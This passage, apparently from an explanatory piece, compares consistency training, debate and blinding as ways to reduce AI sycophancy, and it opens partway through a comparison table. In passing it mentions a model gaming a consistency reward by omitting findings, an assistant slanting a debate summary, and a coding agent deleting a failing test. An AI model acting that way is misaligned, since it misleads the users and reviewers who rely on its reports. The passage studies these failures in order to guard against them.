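| Consistency training | Nothing | Matched prompts, a reliable judge and a training run | The model drifts over a long conversation or responds to cues that training did not cover |
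| Debate | Read both cases and decide | Two advocates for each question, and the user's time | The assistant slants its summary of the debate, or the user discounts the opposing case |

Consistency training requires the least effort from users but is the hardest for them to check. They have to trust the developer's choice of prompts and judge, and a model can satisfy a consistency reward by leaving out the same finding for everyone. Debate is easier to check because users see both cases, but they have to weigh the cases themselves. That is a lot to ask of someone who wanted a quick answer, and the people who most need the opposing case may be the least willing to read it.

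Blinding prevents drift most reliably, because a model can't adapt to an opinion it never received. But it has no effect on a fixed bias, and it suits questions of fact better than personal decisions.

Blinding is well suited to cases where an engineer asks an AI assistant to review AI-written code and remarks that it looks ready to merge. The remark contains no information about the code, so software could remove it before the review. If a mistake would be serious, the engineer could also have a second model argue against merging. That task would call for mentioning any failing test that the coding agent had deleted.
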